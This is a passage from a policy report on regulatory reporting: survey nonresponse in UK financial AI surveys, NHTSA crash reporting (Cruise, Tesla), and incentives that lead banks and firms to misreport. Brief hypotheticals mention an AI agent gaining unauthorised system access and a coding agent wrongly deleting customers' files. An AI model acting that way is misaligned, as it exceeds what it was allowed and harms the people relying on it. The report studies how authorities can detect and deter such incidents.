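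A single large firm's failure to respond can distort the results. Suppose respondents report 700 highly material systems, of which vendors supply 371, or 53 percent. If a large bank that built 100 of those systems itself skips the next survey, the vendor share rises to 62 percent (371 of 600), even though no firm has bought a new system. The regulators could guard against this by publishing the vendor share with and without the ten largest reporters.

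Totals need similar care, because they depend on how many firms respond. Highly material systems fell from 16 to about 7 percent of all reported systems even though their number rose, so the total number of reported systems must have at least doubled. But the number of respondents also grew by two thirds, which explains some of the increase.

### What nonresponse does in practice

There is little evidence that the response rate measures the quality of a whole survey, though officials often treat it that way. The National Research Council describes a 2008 review of 59 studies in which Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva found very little correlation between nonresponse bias and the nonresponse rate. This is possible because the response rate supplies only one of the formula's two terms. A survey can also be accurate on one question and badly wrong on another if the people who did not respond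 differ from those who did only on the second.

In one study, the Pew Research Center's usual five-day poll had a response rate of 25 percent, and a longer, more careful version reached 50 percent. The two polls gave statistically indistinguishable results in 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by four to eight points in the other seven. By contrast, a Belgian health survey with a 61 percent response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19 percent lower than that from the country's census, which had a response rate above 96 percent.

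Later research treats response rates as a somewhat better guide to bias. *Against All Odds*, a study of how random samples withstand falling response, cites a 2018 review of 69 papers by Carina Cornesse and Michael Bosnjak, which found less bias in surveys with higher response rates. *Against All Odds* also gives the formal condition for a low rate to be harmless, which is that the chance of answering must be unrelated to what the survey measures. That condition is unlikely to hold for a survey about AI, because firms with an AI programme have somebody to answer the questions and something to report, so they are probably more likely to respond.

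Most research on survey nonresponse concerns households, and the few long studies of businesses differ on whether bias rises as response falls. König, Sakshaug and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in Establishment Survey Nonresponse Rates and Nonresponse Bias*, followed newly recruited workplaces in a voluntary German survey. Response fell from 50.2 percent in 2001 to 34.5 percent in 2017, and bias rose, mainly because of refusals rather than failure to make contact. Response to another voluntary German survey, on job vacancies, also fell between 2010 and 2019, but Küfner, Sakshaug and Zins (2022), in *Analysing establishment survey non-response using administrative data and machine learning*, found no rise in overall bias. Both teams could measure bias because government records covered the workplaces that did not respond.

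Larger workplaces were less likely to take part in the survey that König and colleagues studied, and several American surveys show the same pattern. Respondents to the 2022 UK survey, however, were skewed towards larger firms. Because the direction of the bias differs between surveys, an authority has to determine it for its own survey by comparing the respondents with its list of firms.

The best-known case of a government making a compulsory survey voluntary is Canada's long census form. Until 2006 a sample of households had to complete it by law. In 2011 the government replaced it with a voluntary National Household Survey on much the same subjects, and the response rate dropped from about 94 percent to about 69 percent. Statistics Canada had expected a drop and sent the form to about one household in three, up from one in five. The larger sample kept up the number of completed forms,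 which limits errors due to chance, but it did not correct for differences between people who answer and people who don't. The agency withheld results for many small communities because too few residents had responded. The long form became compulsory again in 2016.

The formula is not enough when participants can also choose which facts to give. The US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry in which companies could report cuts in greenhouse gas emissions from individual projects without giving the whole company's emissions. In *Strategic Environmental Disclosure* (2011), Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon compared electric utilities' reports with their actual emissions. As a group, the participating utilities reported reductions while their emissions rose. Emissions fell among the utilities that did not participate.

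The registry would have had the same problem even if every firm had taken part, so counting the firms that did not answer would not have revealed it. An AI questionnaire that invites firms to "describe examples of responsible use" lets them choose what to report, as the registry did. Asking for every use case above a stated size, or for a total, gives them less choice.

### Learning about the firms that did not answer

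The simplest remedy is to get more firms to answer. According to König and colleagues, a workplace will take part only if it has someone who is allowed to reply, the time and data to do so, and a reason to bother. In a bank, the only person allowed to answer may be an executive who does not know the AI systems and needs help from the engineers who do. The authority can write to a named executive, send the questions early enough for the engineers to help, and ask for records the firm already keeps. The extra answers may be worse, though. The National Research Council cites a study of two American household surveys in which people who were harder to recruit often gave lower-quality answers.

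**Following up a random sample of the silent firms** is the best remedy short of compulsion. In the invented case above, the authority could pick 20 of the 80 silent firms at random and call and visit them until nearly all had answered a few key questions. If 12 of the 20 use AI, the estimate for all silent firms is 60 percent and the overall estimate is 75.5 percent. With only 20 firms, chance could move the overall figure by about seven or eight points either way, giving a range of roughly 68 to 83 percent. That is much narrower than the range of 51.5 to 91.5 percent without the follow-up.

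The authority must choose the 20 at random, because the firms that are easiest to persuade are probably the most like those that have already answered. It must also get answers from nearly all of them. Each firm in the sample represents four, so five refusals would leave 20 firms, a tenth of the whole list, unaccounted for. The National Research Council notes that the need for a nearly complete response makes such follow-ups expensive. Where a few firms dominate a total, as in the vendor figures, the authority should pursue all of those firms and sample the rest at random.

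**The analyst can weight the answers**, counting each one more heavily if it comes from a kind of firm that is underrepresented. The 2022 survey is a good candidate, since the FCA's firms made up 57 percent of the invitations but only 28 percent of the replies. As an invented example, suppose 33 of the Bank's 51 respondents and 8 of the FCA's 20 used machine learning, which would match the published total of 58 percent. Weighting each group by its share of the invitations would lower the estimate to 51 percent, so the correction could be large.

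Weighting assumes that, within each group, the firms that answered resemble those that did not. The National Research Council describes how this assumption failed in surveys of volunteering. Americans who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys, so as response rates fell, surveys probably overstated volunteering more and more. Weighting by age, sex or education could not correct this, because volunteers were more willing to respond within each of those groups too. Similarly, medium-sized insurers that are enthusiastic about AI may well be more willing to answer a survey about it than other medium-sized insurers, in which case weighting by size and industry would not remove the bias.

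Better records help to some extent. When Küfner and colleagues added detailed government data on each workplace to the usual weighting, bias fell further. Replacing the standard statistical model with machine learning reduced it little more. Financial regulators already have records of every firm's size, line of business and accounts, so they are better placed than most survey organisations to use such data in weighting.

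**Governments can compare early and late answers**, because firms that respond only after several reminders may resemble those that never do. Suppose 72 of the first 80 respondents use AI (90 percent), as do 31 of the 40 that needed several reminders (77.5 percent). Another drop of 12.5 points would put the 80 silent firms at 65 percent and all 200 firms at 77.5 percent. This check requires only the date of each reply. But a firm that was merely busy may differ from one whose lawyers told it not to answer, and in the first German survey, refusals drove the growing bias. A large gap between early and late answers is a good reason to worry about bias, though finding a small one is only weak evidence against it.

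Governments can make answering compulsory. Küfner and colleagues cite compulsory business surveys in the United States and the Netherlands with response rates of almost 90 percent, while some voluntary surveys by private research organisations get under 5 percent. These surveys also differ in other ways, so the Canadian case is better evidence of the law's effect. However, compulsion does little to make reluctant firms' answers more accurate.

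An authority that can't do all of this should at least set a rule for when it has to investigate nonresponse bias. US federal agencies must analyse it if they expect fewer than 80 percent of a survey's sample to respond, or fewer than 70 percent to answer a particular question. Both UK surveys with a known response rate would have triggered the US rule, and so would the 2026 questions about agents, which 54 percent of respondents reached.

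### Why authorities still ask politely

A voluntary survey is quick. The 2026 questionnaire opened in July and the results came out before the end of October. Most legislatures could not pass a reporting law in that time, let alone collect data under it. The questions are also easy to change between surveys. The 2024 survey added questions on generative AI, and the 2026 one asked about agents. A statutory form would have taken longer to cover these topics.

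Firms may also be more candid about weaknesses in a voluntary survey than on a form that could lead to a penalty. In 2024, 46 percent of firms that used AI or planned to told the regulators that they only partly understood the AI technologies they used. In 2026, only about half of the full respondents reported ongoing monitoring of their AI, and according to Wraight, 54 percent of respondents said they had difficulty applying their usual rules for managing models to those bought from vendors. Nobody has tested whether firms are more candid in voluntary surveys by asking similar firms the same AI questions in voluntary and compulsory versions, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Supervisors can check some answers against what they see at firms, and the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws its examples of good and poor practice partly from such supervisory work.

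A voluntary survey is therefore most useful when a government is still finding out what exists and which questions firms can answer. It can also show that something is common. If 100 of 200 invited firms report using AI in lending, at least half of the list does so, whatever the other firms do. It is much worse at showing that something is rare, because the firms doing it may be among those that didn't reply. The 2 percent figure for autonomous agents has this weakness.

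### Questionnaires for frontier developers

Frontier developers can already answer a voluntary questionnaire, the reporting framework that the OECD opened in February 2025. It is based on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed on in 2023 as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. Organisations answer a long set of mostly open questions about how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers under their names. About twenty took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as telephone companies and some much smaller firms.

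A percentage of those twenty would mean very little because, as with the 2026 survey in Britain, the organisations put themselves forward and most of them don't build frontier models. An authority would first have to draw up its own list of frontier developers and then see which had answered.

Suppose there are eight developers, six answer, and five of those say they test every new model for dangerous abilities before their own staff start using it. The true share is between 62.5 and 87.5 percent. But the government has little use for an average here. It needs to know which two developers did not answer and why, because a single developer that skips the tests could have a model that helps someone attack a power grid, even if the other seven are careful.

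Most of the statistical remedies for non-response fail with so few firms. If two developers have not answered, there is no point in sampling them at random, because an official can telephone both. Weighting would use a developer that answered to represent one that refused, although the refusal may be the clearest sign that they differ. Two late replies are too few to show a trend. Compelling firms to answer is easier than in banking, though, because the law has to cover only a handful of companies.

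Publishing answers under each developer's name puts some pressure on developers to take part, since customers and journalists can see who is absent. But it also removes much of the candour that makes voluntary surveys worthwhile, because rivals and possible litigants can read the answers as well as governments. Open questions add to the problem by letting each developer describe its best practices and leave out the rest, much as the utilities did with their emissions projects.

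A government could improve such a questionnaire without any new law. It could publish the list of developers it invited and show which of them answered, partly answered or declined each question. It could add a short core of closed questions, such as whether the developer tested every model its staff used in the past year and, if not, how many it left out. It could offer to keep the more sensitive answers confidential. After two or three rounds, the questions that the same developers keep leaving blank would be good candidates for mandatory reporting.

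## Writing a reporting duty that firms will obey

A law can require firms to file reports, but making those reports complete and true is harder. A reporting duty has eight parts: the trigger that starts it, the threshold below which it does not apply, the deadline, the content, the recipient, the rules on confidentiality, the penalty, and any protection for firms that report early. A mistake in any of them can let firms lawfully avoid reporting or give them a good reason to break the law.

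Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has imposed one of the few such duties for AI. Its Standing General Order requires 106 named carmakers, software developers and fleet operators to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person must stay attentive. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. NHTSA answered critics of the order in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), where it kept the order unchanged and announced plans to make it a permanent regulation.

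### Trigger, threshold and deadline

Before the order, carmakers had to report a death only if someone had claimed that a defect was involved, so a fatal crash that led to no claim could stay out of the figures. The reports were quarterly and did not identify cars with automated systems.

Under the order, the reporting deadline runs from when a firm has "notice" of a crash. Notice means information from any source and in any form, including press reports and lawsuits, whether or not the firm has verified it. The order applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if it handed control back to the driver just before impact. A trigger such as "crashes caused by AI" would be much weaker, because a firm could delay reporting until it had finished its own inquiry into the cause.

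Even a broad reporting trigger works only if the firm learns of the incident. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators warn that a severe crash can destroy the equipment a Tesla uses to send crash data, so the company's automated system has nothing to report. Firms should therefore also have to look for incidents by keeping logs, searching them on a schedule, and checking complaints and news reports against them.

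The threshold determines which events are too small to report. For automated driving systems, NHTSA requires reports of property damage above $1,000, and of smaller damage if the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved. This excludes many cases in which another driver bumped a stationary car. For driver assistance the threshold is higher: a death, a trip to hospital, a deployed air bag, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objects that the 2025 version dropped driver-assistance crashes in which the only qualifying consequence was that the car had to be towed. The objection has some force, because the same software error may wreck a parked car in one crash and kill someone in another, and a threshold based on harm captures only the more serious crash.

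Thresholds can also make reported figures improve when little has changed. US factories with at least ten full-time employees have to report their releases of a listed toxic chemical if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Suppose a factory uses 10,200 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 3,900. Its releases have fallen by 2.5 percent, but in the public figures they have fallen from 4,000 pounds to nothing.

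Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used Massachusetts data to estimate how much this matters. According to an EPA summary of the research, the effect accounts for up to 40 percent of the observed decline in the state's reported releases, and ranking factories into four groups by reported releases may put a factory in the wrong group 45 percent of the time. The 40 percent does not measure cheating, because some factories probably cut their use of a chemical for good reasons and happened to fall below the reporting threshold. But a government that credited the whole decline to cleaner factories could have been badly wrong.

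One remedy is to lower the threshold where small amounts matter. The United States cut it to 10 pounds for mercury in 2000 and to 100 pounds for lead in 2001. Another is to require a firm to keep reporting for two or three years after it falls below the threshold, which would have covered the factory above. An AI reporting duty also needs a rule for when to count versions of a system together. If the duty applied to systems with more than a million users, a developer could count two versions of one chatbot as separate systems with 600,000 users each and report neither.

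In 2025, NHTSA extended its deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency made the change because the one-day rule forced firms to keep staff on call at weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. Firms had also complained that reports written in a day were more likely to contain errors. A deadline much longer than five days would make crashes harder to investigate, because evidence disappears and a carmaker can change the software remotely in the meantime.

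Splitting the report in two eases the conflict between speed and completeness. The first report contains whatever the firm knows by the fifth day, and an update is due the following month if important facts have changed. NHTSA expects updates for only 9 percent of its five-day reports on driver assistance and 4 percent of those on automated driving, so the second stage adds little work. The authority should also ask for the date on which the firm first had notice of the crash, so that it can tell a late report from a prompt report of a crash that the firm discovered late.

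### What firms send, and who sees it

Each NHTSA report describes one crash. The order does not require firms to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive, and the senators want it to. NHTSA replies that the order is an early-warning system for finding defects, and that the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. This is a fair answer about any single crash, but without mileage, a rise in a firm's reports may only mean that it has more cars on the road.

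Reporting mileage would add little work if firms did it once a quarter instead of with every crash. NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year, each taking roughly two hours. Quarterly mileage forms from 106 firms would add 424 a year, and if each also took two hours, the total workload would rise by less than 5 percent.

NHTSA used to require a monthly statement from firms with nothing to report, but dropped the requirement in 2025 to save them work. This was probably a mistake, because a month without reports may now mean either that a firm had no crashes or that its database stopped working. Requiring a signed statement forces somebody to check, and if the firm leaves out a crash, the authority can punish it for making a false statement.

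The 2025 version also reduced duplicate reports. When a carmaker and a software developer are both responsible for a vehicle, only one of them now has to report a crash, unless the other has materially different information. NHTSA found that second reports added little and sometimes caused confusion. But they were also an easy way to check the first report, and a shared incident number might have removed most of the confusion.

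Who receives the reports matters because other authorities may need the same facts. NHTSA cannot pass confidential business information from these reports to state governments, some of which run their own reporting schemes. A firm may then file several forms about one crash, and no authority can easily compare them. A better law would name one recipient, use one form and explicitly allow that recipient to share the contents with other regulators, who would be bound by the same duty of secrecy.

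Confidentiality is harder to set because any published fact may harm the firm. NHTSA lets firms claim secrecy for only three items: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its designers intended, and the written narrative. It publishes the rest, apart from personal details. According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and the company had redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same problem with the federal records of further deaths.

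NHTSA receives the full text, but these redactions stop a victim's family, a journalist or an outside engineer from noticing that an account is wrong. An AI incident law could publish the date, the severity and a short factual summary while keeping the engineering detail secret. Each secrecy claim could expire after two years unless the firm gives reasons to renew it.

### When reporting pays

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) offers a simple model of the decision that a firm faces. It adds self-reporting to the standard theory of law enforcement, in which the authority catches only some offenders. In this model, the authority saves money because it does not have to detect offenders who come forward, and those offenders face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

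A firm that weighs only costs will report when

cost of reporting < chance of being caught × penalty for hiding

A hypothetical AI firm's product has harmed some customers, and disclosing this would cost the firm $5 million in lost business and legal claims. The authority has a 10 percent chance of finding out by itself, and the penalty for hiding the harm is $1 million. Hiding it would therefore cost the firm $100,000 in penalties on average, a fiftieth of the cost of disclosing it.

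| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | The firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $100,000 | Hides |
| Penalty rises to $60 million | $5 million | $6 million | Reports |
| Detection becomes certain | $5 million | $1 million | Hides |
| Detection rises to 50 percent and the penalty to $12 million | $5 million | $6 million | Reports |
| Confidentiality cuts the cost of disclosure to $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | Reports |

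If reporting would cost a firm $5 million and the chance of detection is 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed $50 million before the firm reports. A cap on penalties limits what inspectors can achieve through better detection. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and even a firm certain to be caught would rather pay $1 million than $5 million.

In the table, a firm caught hiding pays only the penalty. If the discovery also makes the harm public, the firm loses the $5 million as well. Hiding then costs it $600,000 on average, which is still too little to make it report. But a chance of detection above about 83 percent would now be enough, whereas before even certain detection was not. Publishing the violations that inspectors uncover can therefore strengthen a weak penalty.

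Filling in the form costs too little to explain why a firm would conceal a serious crash. NHTSA's estimates of staff time and wages imply a cost of about $250 per report, though firms that file hundreds may reasonably complain about that.

NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the maximum daily rate, the penalty for one hidden report would take almost five years to reach the $50 million in the example. Daily penalties also give a firm more reason to keep hiding a crash the longer it has hidden it. After a year, a firm that confesses may owe as much as $10 million for the delay. The law can correct this by waiving the penalty for most of those days if the firm comes forward before the authority asks.

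Real firms don't decide quite like this. A manager who withholds a report may have left by the time anyone finds out, and an engineer who disagrees may go to the press. Requiring a named executive to sign each report puts part of the risk on the person who makes the decision. Officials can still use the formula to test a draft law, by putting in a plausible disclosure cost and checking whether honest reporting would cost the firm less than concealment.

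### Banks that report too much

Raising the penalty until every firm reports leads firms to report too much when the duty depends on judgement. Banks must tell the authorities about transactions they suspect of being money laundering, and they face fines if they miss one. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, shows in a formal model that excessive fines push banks to report transactions they hardly suspect, so the authorities receive more reports but learn less from them.

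Suppose an agency has the staff to investigate 1,000 reports of suspected money laundering a year. With moderate fines for failing to report, banks send 2,000 reports, of which 400 concern real laundering. If the agency picks 1,000 at random, it finds about 200 cases. With very high fines, banks send 20,000 reports, of which 600 concern real laundering. The agency now has more reports of real laundering, but if it again picks 1,000 at random, it finds about 30 cases.

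Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, which would make banks think before filing. He finds the available evidence consistent with the model, though this doesn't mean every increase in reporting is noise. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at Italian banks that had on-site inspections with changes at other banks. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially when the authority followed it with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

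The two results are consistent if inspectors teach banks what the authority wants. From a fine for missed cases, a bank learns only that failing to report is risky, while an inspector who goes through its files can also point out which alerts were worth sending. The Italian study did not test this explanation, but the possibility gives officials a reason to spend money on inspections and feedback before they raise fines.

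NHTSA's order mostly avoids the banks' problem because a crash is a physical event, and employees don't have to judge whether a deployed air bag is suspicious. The order can therefore use a broad trigger without overwhelming the agency. A duty on AI firms to report "potentially harmful behaviour" would be much more like the banking rule, since a large chatbot might produce thousands of arguable cases a day. The law should list observable events where it can, such as an AI agent gaining access to a system without permission. For the rest, it could accept monthly counts and a few examples, and reserve heavy penalties for deliberate concealment. A fee for each report would be a bad idea here, because the authority's main worry is that AI firms will report too little.

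### Cruise and Tesla

The order's best-known failure came in October 2023. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging.

In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a criminal fine of $500,000. These sums were small for a company of its size. California hurt it far more by suspending its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, citing misrepresentation of safety information as one of its grounds. Losing a required licence can be the largest part of a firm's penalty for hiding information. Frontier AI developers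 have no licence to lose, so a law that covers them has to deter hiding as strongly through fines or restrictions on selling a model.

The case also shows a weakness in free-text reports. Cruise could describe the collision truthfully but leave out the worst part, which came afterwards. A closed question, such as whether the vehicle moved after hitting a person, would have forced it to either disclose the movement or lie. When an authority discovers an omission, it can add a question about it to the next version of the form.

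NHTSA opened an inquiry in August 2025 after finding that Tesla had reported some crashes several months or more after they happened. The order then in force generally required companies to report within one or five days of learning about a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem, according to Claims Journal (2025).

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, a letter sent to Tesla in October 2025, lists more than a hundred reports that the company may have filed late. For each, it asks when Tesla first had notice and why the report was so late. It also demands a history of system outages since 2021 and asks what Tesla does when a customer complaint or lawsuit alleges a crash that the company's own data do not confirm. Another question is about a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA had seen in a newspaper but not in Tesla's reports.

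The inquiry does not seem to have produced a public outcome, and Tesla's explanation may be right. Even if a technical fault was to blame, Tesla would have breached the order if it had notice from another source. If it had no notice at all, the order's reporting deadline never began to run, however poor the company's data collection was. A regulator can close this gap by requiring firms to test their reporting systems regularly and report any breakdown within days.

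Some people who commented on the order in 2026 wanted independent verification of every report. NHTSA refused, saying that verification would delay reports that are meant to arrive while the evidence is fresh. Instead, it compares them with police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints. This is sensible because an authority can verify a sample later but can't recover lost evidence. The comparison works better the more often outside sources cover the same events. Police nearly always record a fatal crash, but an error inside an AI company may leave no trace outside it.

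### Whether immunity buys candour

The main argument for leniency towards those who report comes from aviation. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff about errors and near misses. The space agency NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots did not trust the aviation regulator with reports of their own mistakes. NASA removes the names before anyone else reads the reports. If the regulator learns of a violation another way, it will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided they reported it to NASA within ten days.

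The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or people whom the regulator has found in violation during the previous five years. It removes the penalty, but the violation stays on the person's record. Within these limits, the system has collected well over a million reports, many about events that the regulator would never have discovered otherwise.

Pilots have a strong interest in safe flying anyway, so a large number of reports doesn't prove that immunity caused them. Denmark provides somewhat better evidence. In 2001 it protected aviation staff who reported their errors, and reports from air traffic controllers rose from a handful a year to several hundred. But the same reform made failure to report an offence, so immunity alone can't explain the increase. The EPA's amnesty for toxic-substance studies also combined leniency with a threat, because companies knew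 that full penalties would return when it ended.

Critics answer that immunity weakens deterrence, and they are right when a firm loses nothing else by reporting. Suppose a firm can save $80,000 by skipping a safety test, but faces a 10 percent chance of a $1 million penalty if it hides this. The expected penalty is $100,000, so a firm that considers only money runs the test. If the authority promises immunity to anyone who reports, the firm can skip the test, report that it did so and keep the $80,000.

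One solution, from the theory of self-reporting, is to charge firms that report a violation slightly less than they could expect to pay if they hid it. If the charge is $90,000, a firm pays less by confessing than by hiding, but still loses money by skipping the test. This works only if disclosure itself costs the firm little. If publicity would cost it $5 million, the firm would be far better off hiding even if the regulator waived the entire charge. To have a reason to report, it would need confidentiality or protection against the use of its report in court.

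Immunity works best for honest mistakes that the authority would rarely find and that nobody profited from, such as a pilot misreading an altitude or an AI agent briefly having access to the wrong files. The deterrence argument is stronger when the breach was profitable or deliberate. It also is when the authority would have learned of the event anyway, because it then gives up a penalty for little or no information. The Cruise crash happened on a city street and was in the news within hours, so immunity would not have alerted NHTSA to it, although it might have produced a fuller account.

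AI firms may also have less reason than pilots to avoid errors. A pilot is usually on board the aircraft, while a company may profit for years from a risk that falls on other people. A cautious law would therefore protect individual employees generously and companies narrowly. Reports of near misses could go to a body with no power to punish, as in aviation, and reports of serious incidents to the regulator. A company that reported promptly would pay a reduced penalty for the underlying breach and none for honest errors that it corrected within a month. It would get no reduction if it knew the report was false.

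## Recognising reports bent by self-interest

Before an authority can punish a firm for knowingly filing a false report, it must notice that the report is false, and it rarely has the true figure to compare with it. Economists who study banks and polluters get around this by working out when a firm would gain most from understating a figure, then looking at whether its figures are too low at those times. There is usually no reason for honest mistakes to follow the firm's interests.

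An official can borrow four tests from these studies. Does a firm report worse figures once they can no longer harm it? When several firms describe the same thing, do the lowest figures come from those with the most to gain? Do figures cluster just short of a limit? Do firms change their behaviour when they expect someone to measure it? A yes to any of these can have an innocent explanation, and much of the work in the studies goes into ruling such explanations out.

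### Figures that cost the firm money

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do. Capital is expensive, and riskier loans require more of it. Under international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate each loan's risk, so a low estimate saved them money.

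Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that chose to use their own estimates of default risk to determine how much capital they had to hold. The banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages, as supervisors approved each model. In the meantime they estimated default risk for both groups of loans, but the estimates affected capital only for loans that had moved. Two banks lending to the same company could therefore both estimate its risk of defaulting within a year when the estimate affected only one bank's capital. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they determined a bank's capital.

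Among the loans that had moved, borrowers also defaulted more often than the banks had estimated:

| Bank's estimate of default risk | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loans, from estimates | The same, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 percent | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4 to 1.1 percent | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
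| Over 1.1 percent | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Random errors could produce part of this pattern, but not all of it. A bank will have accidentally underestimated the risk of many of the loans it rates safest and overestimated the risk of many it rates riskiest. If that were the whole explanation, the bottom row would show fewer defaults than the banks estimated, but it shows more. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

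Bad luck is not a good explanation either, because the shortfall appeared every year until 2012, in both a downturn and a recovery. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans than on those that had not moved, which suggests they knew about the risk.

The study's main weakness is that loans did not move in random order. Supervisors held back loans whose models they did not yet trust. That should have left the better models in the first group, but a bank might still have won early approval for models that happened to be optimistic. Behn and colleagues think this unlikely, because estimates for existing loans hardly changed when the loans moved. Most of the understatement came from new loans, for which a bank may have stopped recording bad impressions that no document would reveal, such as doubts about a borrower's managers. An AI developer could similarly leave its old test scores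 alone and choose easier tests for its next model, so officials should look for changes to old reports and also compare the methods behind new ones.

Banks also understate risk more when they most need the savings. For their trading business, they report a figure called value at risk, which their losses should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators multiply this figure by three or more to set the capital for trading. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher figure, but its losses should not exceed that figure more often. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a cautious bank and a reckless one should each average about 0.6 days on which losses exceed the figure.

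In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted the days of excess losses at 16 large banks in North America and Europe, in 497 quarterly records from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 per quarter, close to what honest reporting would produce. But when a bank began a quarter with one standard deviation less capital (a typical amount of variation), it had 1.17 more days of excess losses in that quarter. By a rough calculation, such a bank was understating its trading risk by about 20 percent.

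The financial crisis could have caused this without any dishonesty, since falling markets drained banks' capital and made their models fail at the same time. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. They also used the penalty rules, under which a bank with five or more days of excess losses in a year faces closer scrutiny and usually a higher capital charge. A bank below that line has a strong reason to report cautiously, but a bank that expects to cross it anyway has less to lose from one more bad day. Banks on course for five to nine such days in the year averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks on course for fewer than five.

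Only 24 records came from banks on course to cross the line, and these banks may simply have had worse models. The gap was about as large among banks closer to the line, but even those banks had anywhere from two to seven days of excess losses over the previous nine months.

An official can compare what an AI developer says about the same model in two places where its incentives differ. Suppose a law puts stricter duties on models that can work unsupervised for more than a day. A developer tells the authority that its new model can work unsupervised for six hours, while its sales staff tell customers that it can run for a week. Sales staff exaggerate, so the contradiction proves little by itself. But the official can ask for the test results behind both statements and check whether the contracts promise what the sales staff said.

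The authority can also build such a comparison into a new reporting duty. It could collect error rates for every AI use case from the start, but in the first year attach consequences to only half of them, chosen at random. Suppose firms report an error rate of 4 percent for the use cases without consequences and 2.5 percent for the rest. The consequences have then changed either the reports or the systems, since a firm can fix a faulty model, whereas the German banks could not make a borrower safer by estimating its risk. To find out which, the authority would have to retest a sample of systems from each half.

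### Several accounts of the same thing

Large American loans often come from a syndicate, a group of banks that each provide part of the money. Regulators collect the larger banks' separate estimates of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014) used these estimates in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* to compare how 15 banks rated the same borrowers, across 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. On average, one bank put the risk of default 25 percent below the median estimate for the loan, and another put it 69 percent above.

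Banks can honestly disagree about default risk, but here the lower estimates tended to come from banks with less capital. Banks with a capital ratio one percentage point lower gave estimates 0.07 percentage points lower, on loans where the typical estimate was 0.7 percent. Cutting an estimate from 1.5 to 0.8 percent reduces the capital required for an average loan by about a sixth.

Plosser and Santos considered several innocent explanations:

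| Innocent explanation | What it predicts | What they found or argued |
|---|---|---|
| Banks short of capital are bad at modelling | Errors in both directions | Their estimates leaned low |
| Banks that lose money learn that their loans are risky | Higher estimates when capital falls | Lower estimates |
| Some banks are bolder than others | Low estimates at those banks whether or not capital is short | The same bank's estimates fell along with its capital |
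| Choosy banks join only the loans they think are safe | No link at banks that arranged the loan, which have other reasons to take part | A stronger link at those banks |

The link was also stronger for privately owned borrowers. There is less public information about them, so banks have to rely more on their own judgement. The published version of the study, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reaches the same overall conclusion.

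The study's main weakness is that it compares banks only with each other. If every bank in a syndicate lowered its estimate by the same amount, the median would fall too and no bank would stand out. On average only 2.4 banks gave estimates for each loan, so the median was often the midpoint between two banks' estimates.

An AI developer and its business customers can also describe the same events. Suppose a developer reports that its coding agent wrongly deleted customers' files 30 times in a quarter. The authority randomly picks 10 of the developer's 100 business customers, which are all of similar size, and finds 12 such deletions in their records. That suggests about 120 deletions across all 100 customers. Only three of the 12 appear in the developer's report.

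The other nine may still have an innocent explanation, because a developer can't report what it never learned. So the official checks whether the customers complained at the time. If they sent the developer a support request in six of the nine cases, the developer had the information and left it out. The other three are missing because the developer has no good way of finding out.

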